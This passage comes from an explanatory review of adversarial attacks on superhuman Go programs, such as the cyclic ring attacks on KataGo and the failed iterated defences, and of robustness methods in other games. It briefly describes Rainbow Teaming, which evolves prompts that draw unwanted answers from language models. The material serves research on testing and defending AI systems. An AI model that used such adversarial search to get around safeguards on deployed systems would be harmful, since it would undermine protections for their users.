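| 7 | 20 | 491 | 64 | Inside group with one to three kos |
| 8 | 32 | 308 | 16 | Inside group, most often with one ko |
| 9 | 85 | 1,005 | 512 | Diamond of four stones inside |
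| Total | 282 | 5,114 | | |

The team changed its stopping rule over the nine rounds. It ended the first two attacks because the victim's search meant that further training games needed a lot of compute. By round 5, progress had become so slow that the team gave up on reaching high visit counts, and from round 6 it planned each attack around a rough limit on training steps. It trained a9 for longer because this adversary tested the final victim, and no later victim trained against it.

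### Every adversary against every victim

Tseng and colleagues then played every adversary against every victim. The table shows which side usually won when the first few versions played each other and the victim used 16 visits.

| | a0 | a1 | a2 | a3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| v0 | Adversary | Adversary | Adversary | Adversary |
| v1 | Victim | Adversary | Adversary | Adversary |
| v2 | Victim | Victim | Adversary | Adversary |
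| v3 | Victim | Victim | Victim | Adversary |

Each victim beats all earlier adversaries, and each adversary beats the current victim and all earlier victims. With 256 visits, a victim soon beat the adversary it was training against in more than 95% of games. It rarely reached 100%, although these adversaries play Go very badly.

With only 4 visits, the victims still often lost to attacks they had trained against. In round 9, the victim won about 97% of its games at 300 visits throughout the run, while its win rate at 8 visits rose from 49% to 74%. Its network was still getting better at judging these positions, even though search at 300 visits already compensated for most of its mistakes.

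Some later rounds depart from the pattern. The adversaries a5, a6 and a8 did poorly against their own victims, v5, v6 and v8, once those victims used 16 visits or more. But a9 beat every victim in the series, even at 4,096 visits. The team therefore thinks the three weaker adversaries got stuck refining the first attack that somewhat worked, rather than that their victims were especially robust.

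Each new version beat all the old opponents, so the versions did not cycle like rock-paper-scissors strategies. But a cycle does appear once ordinary play is included. The final victim, v9, beats a0, a0 beats v0, and v0 wins 66% of its games against v9 when both use 4,096 visits. Nine rounds of defence had lowered KataGo's ordinary strength by about 107 Elo points, though v9 was still clearly superhuman.

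### Why remembering attacks was not enough

The victims retained their defences against old attacks partly because KataGo trains on a pool of recent games, which was large enough to hold the games from all earlier rounds. A victim in round 9 was therefore still training on games against a0. The team had not planned this, but thinks it probably helped.

The adversaries trained on a smaller pool of games, and each round's games dropped out of it during the next round. Each new adversary still beat the earlier victims. So the weakness that a9 exploits was probably present throughout the series, and training on the original attack and those of eight later adversaries did not remove it.

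Suppose there are 100 kinds of ring, and each round teaches the victim to recognize one of them. After nine rounds, the victim would beat all nine adversaries it has met but still misjudge the other 91 kinds of ring. The results would look like those in the table. If the victim had learned to tell whether any ring is alive, the next adversary could win only with an attack that doesn't use rings.

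The victims also saw less variety than the number of training games suggests. An adversary tends to settle on one way of winning and repeat it, so thousands of games against it may contain the same few shapes. A victim can win those games by learning that a ring around a particular shape in a particular part of the board is dangerous.

Both defences and attacks partly carried over to opponents they had not trained against. Tseng and colleagues tested the series of victims against the continuous adversary, which had trained against KataGo's official networks and which none of the victims had met. The victims got steadily better against it up to v4, then stopped improving, and it won only 5% of its games against v9. The last adversary in the series, a9, beat the official December 2023 network in 66% of games at 256 visits and 36% at 4,096, without having trained against it. Training on one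 set of rings thus protected v9 quite well against some others, but a9 found a ring that both v9's training and the official network's had missed.

### Testing the ninth victim

A real attacker would not have copies of v1 to v8 to practise on, so the team trained two more adversaries directly against v9. The atari adversary started from an early version of the original adversary that had not yet learned to use rings, and the stall adversary started from the finished version.

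| Adversary | Total training (V100 days) | Share of v9's training | Win rate at 512 visits | At 4,096 | At 65,536 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a9 | 7,337 | 26% | – | 59% | 42% |
| Atari | 1,401 | 5% | 81% | 4% | – |
| Stall | 2,434 | 9% | 91% | 5% | – |

The team counts the training of a0 to a8 as part of v9's training, since the defence could not have worked without them. If we count only v9's own training, about 22,000 days, a9's share rises to a third.

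The atari adversary's success is the most worrying result for the defence at low search. It discovered a cyclic attack on its own, against a network trained on nine ring-using adversaries. After 500 days of training, it won over 60% of its games against v9 at 256 visits. The original adversary had needed longer to do this against the undefended KataGo. Even with no search, the atari adversary won 13% of its games at 512 victim visits, so it doesn't rely on searching more than its victim.

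More search helps v9 much more than it helps the atari and stall adversaries, both of which stopped improving before they could win many games at 4,096 visits. A similar attack might still succeed with longer training, since the original adversary also stopped improving for a time before its sudden improvement. The success of a9 at 65,536 visits is hard to explain from its training, in which v9 never used more than 512 visits.

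By exploitability alone, v0 is a more dangerous opponent for v9 than a9 is. At 4,096 visits, v0 gets an average payoff of 0.32 against v9 just by playing good Go, while a9's 59% win rate gives it 0.18. At 65,536 visits, a9 loses more games than it wins. But v0 wins as a slightly stronger player would, while a9 wins because v9 makes a mistake that an amateur would avoid. A program can therefore have an obvious weakness even if it loses little to its worst known opponent.

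### How the attacks differ on the board

All the adversaries in the series and both new ones capture a ring. *Iterated adversarial training*, a page on the attack project's website, goes through a game for each of the three attacks on v9.

Against v9 at 65,536 visits, a9 completes a diamond of four stones in the centre at move 39. It plays around the diamond and lets v9 cut off and surround the four stones, so that v9's stones form a ring by move 80. For a while, a9 lets the ring grow. It completes the outer encirclement at move 193, when the ring is already lost, and captures the ring at move 231.

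The atari adversary uses a normally strong shape called a bamboo joint, in which two pairs of stones face each other across a gap one point wide. If the opponent plays on one of the two points in the gap, the owner plays on the other, and the pairs stay connected. The adversary gets v9 to build a large ring that includes several of these joints, then spends over 100 moves enclosing the ring. The adversary leaves many of its own stones in atari, so v9 could capture some of them at any time.

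At move 217 of the sample game, the adversary threatens to split the bamboo joints. The victim, v9, connects at moves 218 and 220, and each connection uses up one of the ring's liberties. Another mistake at move 222 lets the adversary capture everything on the next move. Instead of connecting, v9 only had to capture one of the stones in atari. Connecting a bamboo joint is such a natural response that the search may not explore the alternatives enough.

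The stall adversary begins by passing, and in the sample game it places its first stone at move 9. When the adversary plays Black, v9 could pass in reply and win by komi, but one of KataGo's default settings prevents this. Turning the setting off defeats the adversary as Black, though Tseng and colleagues expect that training with it off would have produced some other cyclic attack. It isn't clear what the passes achieve. They may lead to positions that v9 has rarely seen, or they may suit the long groups that this adversary tends to build near the edge.

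Those groups seem to serve as a distraction. In the sample game, v9 plays many moves on the left side while the adversary surrounds the ring. At move 232, v9 could still save the ring by attacking a Black group in the lower right corner, but it plays at the top instead. The adversary then fills another liberty, and v9 can no longer save the ring, although it stays on the board until move 341.

To a Go player, these attacks are small variations on one plan. The inside group might be diamond-shaped or contain a ko, and the ring might be nearer the centre, but the defender can usually save the ring by capturing the stones inside it. Tseng and colleagues think that a person who can beat one of these attacks could almost certainly beat them all, but the victims had to learn each variation largely from scratch.

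### How to read the costs

All nine rounds of victim training took only 282 days of compute, about 1.3% of what KataGo's developers had already used on v0. The attacks took 5,114 days, 18 times as much as the victim training. *Adversarial policies in Go* describes defending against any fixed attack as "quick and easy" and suggests that a working defence could build on this.

The attacks also seem to have become harder to find. In round 1, 238 days were enough to train an adversary up to 1,024 visits, while in round 5, 862 days got it only to 32. *Beyond the board*, the team's summary on the Alignment Forum, says that new attacks on the defended programs require more training compute than attacks on the undefended KataGo. If so, the experiment ended too early. The adversaries of rounds 5, 6 and 8 were weak, and the team doubts that training against weak adversaries improves a victim much,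 so only five or six of the nine rounds may have provided useful training.

But the compute needed for an attack does not rise steadily. The team estimates that it wasted 420 of the 1,195 days of compute in round 4 by training against an intermediate version of the victim. In round 9, the adversary improved faster than in rounds 5, 6 and 8, although its victim had received the most training. If cyclic attacks had been running out, round 9 should have been the hardest. The atari adversary is further evidence that they were not running out, since it found a new attack at low search with less compute than the original one took.

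Whether more rounds would help depends on how the attacks are related. A commenter on *Beyond the board* suspected that several of them work by delaying the disaster beyond what the network can predict, while the search values the dangerous line too low to explore it. He asked whether all the attacks exploit the same fault or different ones. A single fault would explain why a9 works against so many networks, and removing it might stop every cyclic attack. Yet the network had nine rounds of training in which to correct such a fault, and it learned narrower defences instead.

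The evidence seems to favour the pessimistic reading for this method. Some protection carried over to new attacks, so repeating the procedure would probably make KataGo harder to beat. But there is little sign that KataGo was close to learning a general rule for rings.

### Two routes to a robust Go program

Tseng and colleagues propose two approaches, which they regard as complementary. One is to find many more attacks by reducing the compute each attack needs. A round in their experiment took about 600 days of compute on average, almost all of it for the adversary. A hundred such rounds would take about 60,000 days, well over the roughly 41,500 that KataGo's developers had used by May 2024. If an attack needed no more compute than a defence, a hundred rounds would take about 6,300 days.

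"Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?" mentions two techniques that might speed up the search. Relaxed adversarial training looks for a description of a situation in which the program would fail, without producing the situation itself. Latent adversarial training disturbs the numbers inside the network directly. In Go, this could avoid the hundreds of moves needed to build a ring. But a disturbance inside the network might not correspond to any position on a board, and training against it could then teach the program nothing useful about rings.

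The other route is to make the victim learn more from each attack. The team doesn't propose an algorithm for this, and says that existing methods of training Go programs don't generalize in this way. But the first route may fail without it. The invented count of capturing races in the previous section gave 7,776 combinations. At about 31 days of victim training per round, covering them one at a time would take over 240,000 days, even if finding the attacks took no time. The victim would have to learn about many combinations from each attack, or train against many attacks at once.

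Recent work on other games has mostly followed the first route. It often uses quality-diversity search, which keeps the best solution it finds of each kind. This suits the problem because ordinary adversary training tends to settle on one attack. The 2025 thesis *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* presents one such method, MADRID, which searches for situations in which a trained agent fails, without training an adversary. The thesis contrasts this with the attack on KataGo and the best-response search of Timbers and colleagues, which both rely on reinforcement learning and compute-heavy tree search.

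*Tournament Informed Adversarial Quality Diversity* (2026) draws a similar contrast with self-play, which searches for the most robust player rather than all the ways to beat a given opponent. Its approach, GAME, applies to contests between two sides. The paper also describes Digital Red Queen, in which a language model evolves small programs that fight to survive inside a simulated computer. Each new program competes against all the earlier champions, much as the KataGo victims kept training against old adversaries. Unlike the KataGo experiment, Digital Red Queen also preserves different kinds of program within each round.

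These methods could supply more varied attacks, but apparently no one has published an attempt to defend a strong Go program with them. A cyclic attack may also be a hard case for MADRID's approach. Positions that KataGo misjudges are fairly easy to find, and Wu's volunteers found them by hand. Training the adversary takes a lot of compute because it must also learn to reach such a position against an opponent that makes its own choices. For defence, though, the positions alone might be enough, since KataGo can start self-play games from them.

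The second route has received less attention in Go. The closest example is the hybrid network of Ju and colleagues, but nobody seems to have tested such a network against repeated rounds of attack.

Tseng and colleagues also mention training against a whole population of strategies, and updating the victim while somebody is trying to exploit it. The second defence drops the assumption that the victim never changes. An adversary needs a very large number of games to learn its attack, so the owner of an online Go service might notice the attack and retrain the program in time. Such updates would not protect a program like KataGo, because an attacker can download a copy and practise against it in private.

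## 2017–2026: leagues, equilibrium methods and agents outside Go

Training against a population of opponents predates the attacks on KataGo. DeepMind researchers published a general method for it in 2017, and DeepMind used a related method for the video game StarCraft II in 2019. Other methods change the objective so that an agent aims for an equilibrium instead of trying to beat its latest copy. Tseng and colleagues suggested both approaches for Go but tested neither, so most of the evidence comes from other games.

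### Policy-space response oracles

Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, call their recipe policy-space response oracles, or PSRO. A policy is a strategy, and an oracle is a learner that finds a good response to given opponents. PSRO keeps a growing list of strategies and repeats four steps:

1. Play the listed strategies against each other and record the average payoffs in a table.
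2. Treat the table as a small game in which each player's only move is to pick a strategy from the list, and solve it. The solution gives each strategy a probability.
3. Freeze the listed strategies and train a new one by reinforcement learning against opponents drawn with those probabilities.
4. Add the new strategy to the list.

In the earlier example with the amateur A, the champion C and the trick player T, suppose the list starts with A. The best response to A is C, so C joins the list. The solution to the small game between A and C is to play C every time. The best response to C is T, so T joins next. Plain self-play could have stopped at C, because a half-learned version of T loses to C. PSRO can still find T because its new learner starts from scratch and doesn't have to reach T by small changes to C.

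With all three on the list, the solution is the equal mixture described earlier. In real Go, the loop could continue. A fourth player, R, might play like C but judge rings correctly, and so beat A and T in 95% of games and C in 55%. R would average about 0.63 against the mixture, so PSRO would add R, and the next solution would play R every time. But the learner has to find R first, and in the nine-round experiment with KataGo, each victim learned to beat the rings it had met and still lost to the next adversary.

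The probabilities in step 2 need not come from an equilibrium. If the new strategy trains against all earlier ones equally often, PSRO becomes a form of fictitious play. If it trains only against the newest, PSRO repeatedly computes a best response to the last version, as in the plain self-play example with rock-paper-scissors. With equilibrium probabilities and exact best responses, PSRO becomes the older double oracle algorithm, which always reaches an equilibrium in a finite two-player zero-sum game. This is because any strategy that can still gain against the current mixture must be new to the list, and a finite game eventually runs out of new strategies.

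Double oracle can take a very long time. Lanctot and colleagues point out that it may have to list every strategy in the game, as it does in rock-paper-scissors. PSRO replaces the exact best response with whatever its learner finds. If the learner misses T, the loop may stop at C, as self-play does.

Lanctot and colleagues also point out that a strategy trained only against an equilibrium mixture doesn't learn to handle situations that no strategy in the mixture reaches. They therefore give every listed strategy a minimum probability, so that even weak ones come up occasionally. This helps against old strategies, but not against one that no learner has found.

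Each round also needs a full training run, in which the new learner may have to relearn the basics. In Go, each run could take as long as training the original cyclic adversary. A parallel version, developed to save time, trains a fixed number of levels at once.

### AlphaStar's league

AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for StarCraft II, learned in a league with different kinds of agents. Ding (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a Princeton doctoral thesis, describes their roles:

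- Main agents train against themselves and against earlier versions of all the agents in the league.
- Main exploiters train only to beat the main agents.
- League exploiters train against all earlier agents in the league.

A main exploiter is an adversary inside the training loop. It only has to beat the main agent, so it can use a strange strategy that a copy of the main agent would never try. Plain self-play includes no such adversary. Agents trained that way also tend to lose the ability to beat old opponents, whereas a league keeps frozen versions of those opponents available.

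The agents play more often against opponents they have trouble beating. Ding uses a similar rule to train an agent against a game's built-in characters, where the chance of meeting an opponent is proportional to one minus the agent's win rate against it. An agent that beats one character in 95% of games and another in 50% will meet the second ten times as often. This reduces the time an agent spends on opponents it no longer learns from.

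A main exploiter's task still differs from victim-play because the main agent keeps learning while the exploiter looks for a weakness. If a weakness takes as long to find as KataGo's did, the main agent may change many times before any exploiter finds it, and the weakness may survive those changes.

### A fresh opponent against the league

Agents in a league can therefore do well against each other and still be vulnerable to an opponent from outside it. Ding describes a test of this, first published in *FightLadder* (2024), that used the fighting game Street Fighter II. Both players control the character Ryu, and the agents see only the images on the screen. The researchers trained agents with five methods, froze the agent with the highest Elo rating from each method, and trained a new opponent against each frozen agent until the opponent stopped improving.

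In the table, "independent learning" means that both sides train at the same time against each other's current version, which is close to plain self-play. In the two-speed version, one side learns much more slowly. Each cell lists the agent on the left of the screen first.

| Training method | Training steps (millions) | Best Elo rating | New opponent's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only against the built-in opponent | – | – | 99% / 99% |
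| Independent learning | 46 / 46 | 1082 / 1164 | 96% / 91% |
| Two-speed independent learning | 51 / 46 | 1080 / 919 | 96% / 90% |
| Fictitious self-play | 262 / 244 | 1079 / 1150 | 100% / 95% |
| PSRO | 176 / 161 | 1262 / 1517 | 97% / 88% |
| League | 647 / 630 | 1682 / 1503 | 94% / 94% |

At one stage of league training, the main agent playing on the left beat every agent playing on the right with a high win rate, except the current right-side main agent. Although it showed almost no weaknesses in the league's own results, a new opponent could learn to beat the league's best agents in 94% of games, an average payoff of 0.88 on a scale from −1 to 1.

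Ding concludes that methods like PSRO and league training can improve robustness, since the agent that trained only against the built-in opponent lost slightly more often. The table supports a weaker conclusion, because independent learning did about as well as the league with less than a tenth of the training steps, and the uncertainties of up to five percentage points are larger than most of the differences. The league's best left-hand agent was rated 600 Elo points above the one from independent learning, but was almost as easy to exploit.

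The test is also somewhat unfair to PSRO and fictitious self-play. Their theorems concern a mixture of strategies, but the researchers tested only the highest-rated member. As in rock-paper-scissors, a mixture can be unexploitable even if each of its members is easy to beat. Testing the whole mixture would have shown more directly whether the theory works in practice. However, people usually download and use a single network, as they do with KataGo.

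All of these agents were fairly weak. The hardest built-in opponent, rated 1395 on the left and 1541 on the right, beat most of the top agents. People could also beat the trained agents fairly consistently with simple tactics, such as staying defensive and using well-timed low kicks. So the results don't establish how a league would do at KataGo's level, where the remaining mistakes should be much harder to find.

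### More opponents make the attack slower

Gleave and colleagues had found that a robot retrained against one adversary lost to the next. Czempin and Gleave (2022) suspected that the robot had faced too few kinds of opponent. In *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training*, they measured how long an attack took instead of the win rate at its end, which can hide that time.

The researchers trained one agent, the protagonist, against a population of opponents that shared a network design and a goal and differed only in their random starting weights. They alternated between training the opponents against a frozen protagonist and training the protagonist against all the frozen opponents. Each opponent trained for as many steps as the protagonist, so with $n$ opponents the total training was $n + 1$ times the protagonist's own.

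One of their two test games was Laser Tag, in which two players move around a grid and score by hitting each other with a light beam. The researchers trained five victims by ordinary self-play for 25 million steps each, then attacked each with three new adversaries. On average, an adversary needed fewer than 15 million steps to start winning. Some victims were hard to attack, and on average the adversaries got worse after about 20 million steps.

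The team then trained protagonists with 20, 40, 60 and 80 opponents. New adversaries generally took longer to find a winning strategy against protagonists that had faced more opponents, although the results were noisy. With 80 opponents, training one protagonist took about 2 billion steps in total, 81 times as many as self-play. The defender has to do this extra training in advance, while an attacker only has to train one adversary.

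The other game, Simple Push, has two landmarks, and only the defender knows which is the real target. The defender tries to stay close to it, and the aggressor tries to keep the defender away while getting close itself. The attack failed until the researchers let the players send each other meaningless signals, which made the victim's input larger without changing the rules of movement. Even then, the attack was strong only when the adversary played the defender. Czempin and Gleave suspect that the aggressor has to watch the defender to work out which landmark is real, so a defender can mislead it.

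In this game, adversaries did no better than ordinary self-play opponents against population-trained protagonists, and training against more than two opponents brought no significant further improvement. The game may be too small to allow many different attacks.

Unlike the rival Go programs that also misjudge rings, these opponents train to beat one protagonist, so they could in principle discover something like the cyclic attack. But random starting weights alone don't ensure that they find different attacks. If the same weakness is easiest for all of them to exploit, 80 opponents may mostly train the protagonist against that one weakness. In Go, each opponent might also have to train for a very long time. If each needed as much training as KataGo, a population of only 20 would bring the total to 21 times KataGo's own training.

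### Minimizing regret

Poker researchers have mostly tried to compute an equilibrium directly instead. Their main tool is regret minimization. For every available choice, a player keeps a running total of how much more it would have earned by always making that choice.

In rock-paper-scissors, a player who throws rock against paper loses. Paper would have drawn and scissors would have won, so the player's regret is 1 for paper and 2 for scissors. Under regret matching, a common rule, the player chooses the next move with probability proportional to its positive regret, which gives scissors two thirds of the time and paper one third.

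This simple bookkeeping limits exploitability. Let $R_1$ and $R_2$ be the two players' largest total regrets after $T$ rounds, and let $\bar{x}$ and $\bar{y}$ be their average strategies. The first player's best fixed choice would have earned that player's actual total plus $R_1$, and the second player's best fixed choice would have earned the second player's actual total plus $R_2$. The two actual totals cancel because the game is zero-sum. If the value of the game is zero, this leaves

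$$\text{exploitability}(\bar{x}) + \text{exploitability}(\bar{y}) = \frac{R_1 + R_2}{T}$$

Under regret matching, the total regrets grow at most in proportion to $\sqrt{T}$. The right-hand side therefore shrinks towards zero, and its upper bound halves whenever the number of rounds quadruples. The result covers every possible opponent. Like Robinson's theorem about fictitious play, it applies to the average strategies, not the latest ones.

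Poker has many decisions in each game, so counterfactual regret minimization keeps separate totals for each one. In its basic form, it updates them throughout the game tree, including in situations that the current strategies would never reach, so it also corrects play in rare positions. AlphaZero, by contrast, learns only from the games it plays. But counterfactual regret minimization can visit every position only if the game is small enough. Czempin and Gleave note that it has difficulty scaling to large numbers of possible states, and Go is far larger than the forms of poker in which researchers have used it.

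Later poker programs often replace the totals with neural networks that estimate them. The equation above still holds for the true regrets, but using a network's estimates doesn't guarantee that those regrets stay small. *AlphaExploitem* (Murgoci, Spaan and Oren, 2026) lists DeepStack, Libratus and Pluribus among the programs that approximate an equilibrium. Libratus beat human professionals, which is strong evidence of skill, but those wins alone establish no more about exploitability than KataGo's wins do.

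### What an equilibrium player gives up

An equilibrium strategy in two-player poker, like the even mix in rock-paper-scissors, is safe but doesn't take full advantage of weak opponents. Murgoci and colleagues trained a program to use its memory of earlier hands against such opponents. In Leduc, a small version of poker, it won about 1.0 big blinds (the standard betting unit) per hand from a set of deliberately flawed players. A version of AlphaHoldem, an earlier program without this memory, won about 0.5. In the even smaller Kuhn poker, the two programs won about 0.38 and 0.03, respectively.

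Murgoci and colleagues report that their program loses nothing against equilibrium opponents. This is reassuring about its basic play, but equilibrium opponents are a weak test for hidden weaknesses because they don't look for them. An adversary could also exploit a program that adapts to its opponents by playing badly until it adapts and then taking advantage of the change.

### DeepNash

Stratego is a two-player board game in which players can't see the ranks of their opponent's pieces. According to Tseng and colleagues, its game tree is $10^{175}$ times as large as Go's. DeepMind's DeepNash learned the game by self-play, with a modification meant to bring its play close to an equilibrium.

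To prevent cycling, DeepNash's method adds a penalty for moving away from a reference strategy. If $D$ measures the difference between two strategies, $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the players' reference strategies, and $\eta$ sets the strength of the penalty, the first player's payoff becomes

$$u_\eta(a, b) = u(a, b) - \eta\, D(a, r_1) + \eta\, D(b, r_2)$$

The second player's payoff is the negative of this, so the game remains zero-sum. The players' strategies then spiral towards a solution of the modified game instead of circling forever. This solution becomes the new reference, and the process repeats. If the solution and the reference coincide, both penalties are zero and the players have reached an equilibrium of the original game.

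This argument assumes that the players adjust their strategies exactly. DeepNash instead uses a neural network that learns from a sample of games, so the mathematics explains why it should avoid cycling but doesn't set an upper limit on how much a new adversary could win. Nobody can calculate that limit for a game as large as Stratego, and the evidence for DeepNash's strength comes from matches.

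Tseng and colleagues hope that PSRO or DeepNash might discover strategies like the cyclic attack and train them away. DeepNash seems less promising. Its penalty addresses cycling between strategies, but rings of stones seem to be a problem because ordinary games hardly ever test them. An agent that still learns from its own games could leave the same positions unexamined. PSRO at least trains a separate opponent against frozen strategies, much like the attack that found the weakness in KataGo. Its main drawback is that this would take an enormous amount of compute in Go.

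### An attacker that removes actions

Kujur (2026), in *When Actions Disappear*, tested self-play agents against an attacker that deletes their legal options instead of playing against them. Before some of the victim's decisions, the attacker removes a legal option, always leaving at least one. The victim doesn't know that anything is missing. The attacker learns by trial and error which deletions hurt the victim most, and the victim continues to train under them.

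Kujur ran the test in several sizes of Leduc poker. The table shows the average result per hand for a victim that uses a neural network.

| Cards in the deck | Victim's possible decision situations | Nothing removed | Random removal | Learned removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | about 50 | −0.10 | −1.17 | −2.57 |
| 10 | 389 | −0.15 | −0.60 | −2.74 |
| 20 | 1,496 | −0.18 | −0.68 | −3.19 |
| 40 | 5,531 | −0.09 | −0.63 | −3.00 |

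The attacker does so much damage because of where it removes options. In the smallest of these games, the victim lost 2.32 per hand under learned removal, but only 1.03 when Kujur limited random removal to the same number of situations. The attack still worked when the attacker couldn't see the victim's private card, but the loss fell to 1.71.

In a small grid game, a prey tries to reach a goal while a predator tries to catch it. Removing the prey's "up" move in every position made no difference, because the prey found another way. An attacker that chose which move to remove in each position reduced the prey's average reward from 0.70 to −0.58. Neural fictitious self-play, which averages over past strategies to approach an equilibrium, didn't protect its agents either. In the 10-card game, their result fell from −0.13 to −1.89 per hand.

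These losses aren't comparable to KataGo's. Kujur acknowledges that the attacker controls the environment, as a company running a platform might, and no ordinary opponent can delete a move. The deletions also change the game itself. A poker player who can't fold a terrible hand will lose money even with perfect play, so some of the loss would remain however well the victim had learned. Measuring the victim's own mistakes would require comparing it with the best possible player under the same deletions. The study is better evidence that self-play agents depend on certain options than that an opponent could exploit them through legal play.

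### Partners who follow different habits

Self-play can leave a different kind of gap in cooperative games. A competitive agent is rewarded for exploiting its copy's mistakes, but Lauffer and colleagues point out that a cooperative agent avoids its partner's weaknesses because exploiting them would lower their shared reward. Two copies can therefore develop habits that work only with each other.

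An adversary that minimizes the shared reward is no better at finding these gaps, because it can refuse to do anything useful. Lauffer and colleagues give the example of a small game where one of the adversary's options gives both players −1 whatever the victim does. The adversary always picks that option, so the victim learns nothing. They therefore require the adversary to be rational, meaning its strategy must be a best response to at least one possible partner. This rules out the −1 option, and the victim can then learn a mixed strategy that earns at least 0.5 on average with any rational partner.

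This rule is hard to enforce while a network learns. Rational policy gradient does it by giving the adversary a practice partner called a manipulator. The adversary only tries to maximize its reward with the manipulator, so it keeps learning to cooperate with somebody. The manipulator adjusts its play so that the adversary learns habits that will fail with the victim. After training, the researchers discard the manipulator and test the adversary with the victim.

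In Overcooked, a game in which two cooks prepare dishes in a cramped kitchen, an agent trained by self-play scored 240 when paired with a copy of itself and 4.6 when paired with an adversary. The agent had learned a routine in which both cooks move around each other clockwise, but the adversary had learned to go counterclockwise, so they got in each other's way. Two people with the same problem would presumably resolve it within seconds.

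In another game, two agents collect coins and earn a reward when they choose the same colour, but can't see each other's position. The two new adversaries both had to be rational. One minimized the victim's reward, and the other looked for a partner with whom the victim did badly but another agent did well. The next table compares agents trained in different ways.

| Victim's training | Reward in training | With the reward-minimizing adversary | With the adversary that compares two agents |
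|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.16 |
| Against an unrestricted adversary | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Against a rational adversary | 0.65 | 0.88 | 0.72 |
| Against a rational adversary that compares two agents | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.84 |

The unrestricted adversary ruined training because it never cooperated. The self-play agent looked almost perfect against one new adversary and failed against the other, so testing it only against the first would have made it seem far more robust than it was. Training with rational adversaries helped against new ones in this game, but the game is small and the new adversaries were of the same general types as those in training.

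### Football, driving and language models

Researchers have also tested agents in richer settings, though not always with a newly trained opponent. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* applies its search method, MADRID, to TiZero, a program that plays simulated football. MADRID divides the pitch into 160 areas and stores a situation for each, according to where the ball is. It makes small changes to a situation and lets TiZero play on from there. MADRID keeps the new situation if TiZero falls further short of a reference program's performance than it did in the one already stored for that area. One failure it found involves the offside rule. Because MADRID creates these situations itself, no opponent had to bring them about in a match.

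The same thesis uses a method called MAESTRO to train agents for laser tag and car racing. MAESTRO keeps a population of opponents and picks the combinations of opponent and racetrack on which the learner has the most room to improve. The evaluation put the racing agents on Formula 1 tracks they had not trained on, against agents trained with other methods and specialists for those tracks. These opponents were unfamiliar, but none had trained to exploit the MAESTRO agent. Doing well against them is therefore evidence that the agent can generalize, but little evidence of how it would fare against an adversary.

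Czempin and Gleave describe a 2021 experiment by Kuutti and colleagues, who trained other vehicles to make a self-driving agent crash. They counted only collisions that the agent could have prevented, since a car can always ram another one. The agent was still vulnerable. It had learned by imitating other drivers, so self-play didn't cause its failures. Kuutti and colleagues then improved it by training it against several of these vehicles at once.

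For language models, the thesis presents Rainbow Teaming, which evolves a varied collection of prompts that lead a model to produce unwanted answers. Meta used it to test its Llama 3 models and make them safer. Like the attack on KataGo, Rainbow Teaming searches for failures in a finished system instead of relying on its average performance. However, a prompt is not a player with a strategy, and the language models did not learn to write through self-play.

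### From Go to other systems

Tseng and colleagues argue from their failed defences that if robustness can't be achieved even in Go, it will probably be harder to achieve in more open-ended applications. They chose Go because they considered it one of the easiest places to build a robust program. KataGo is far better than any human, while image classifiers and language models often struggle to surpass people even on average. An attacker in Go can only make legal moves, and becoming more robust doesn't conflict with playing well. The defenders also knew what kind of attack to expect, and it was simple enough to explain to a novice.

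Go may be unusually easy to attack. A game can last 300 moves and only the final score counts, so an adversary can play badly for 200 moves while it sets a trap. One misjudged group can then decide the game. In Street Fighter, an agent that waited like this would lose the round. Go also depends heavily on whether large groups live or die, which a network has to work out from connections across the whole board. The attackers could also play about a million practice games against a fixed victim. A system without these features might be much safer, even if it were less skilled at its task.

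In other games, simulated robots, fighting-game characters and cooperative cooks all lost to opponents trained against them, so the problem doesn't depend on rings of stones or on the length of a Go game. However, none of these agents was clearly superhuman, and weak agents make many mistakes that an opponent can exploit. Almost all the evidence that superhuman agents have this problem comes from Go.

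In Czempin and Gleave's experiments with small games, some Laser Tag agents were hard to attack, and agents in Simple Push became vulnerable only when the players had more ways to influence each other. This suggests that training can cover a small game fairly well but leaves gaps in a larger one. Driving and conversation offer an opponent far more options than Go does, so training probably leaves more gaps there.

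The results in Go are a counterexample to the general claim that superhuman average performance makes a system robust. How hard other systems will be to defend depends partly on whether attackers can practise against them in private, as they can with KataGo. Pelrine's wins against programs he couldn't query suggest that keeping a system closed gives only partial protection.
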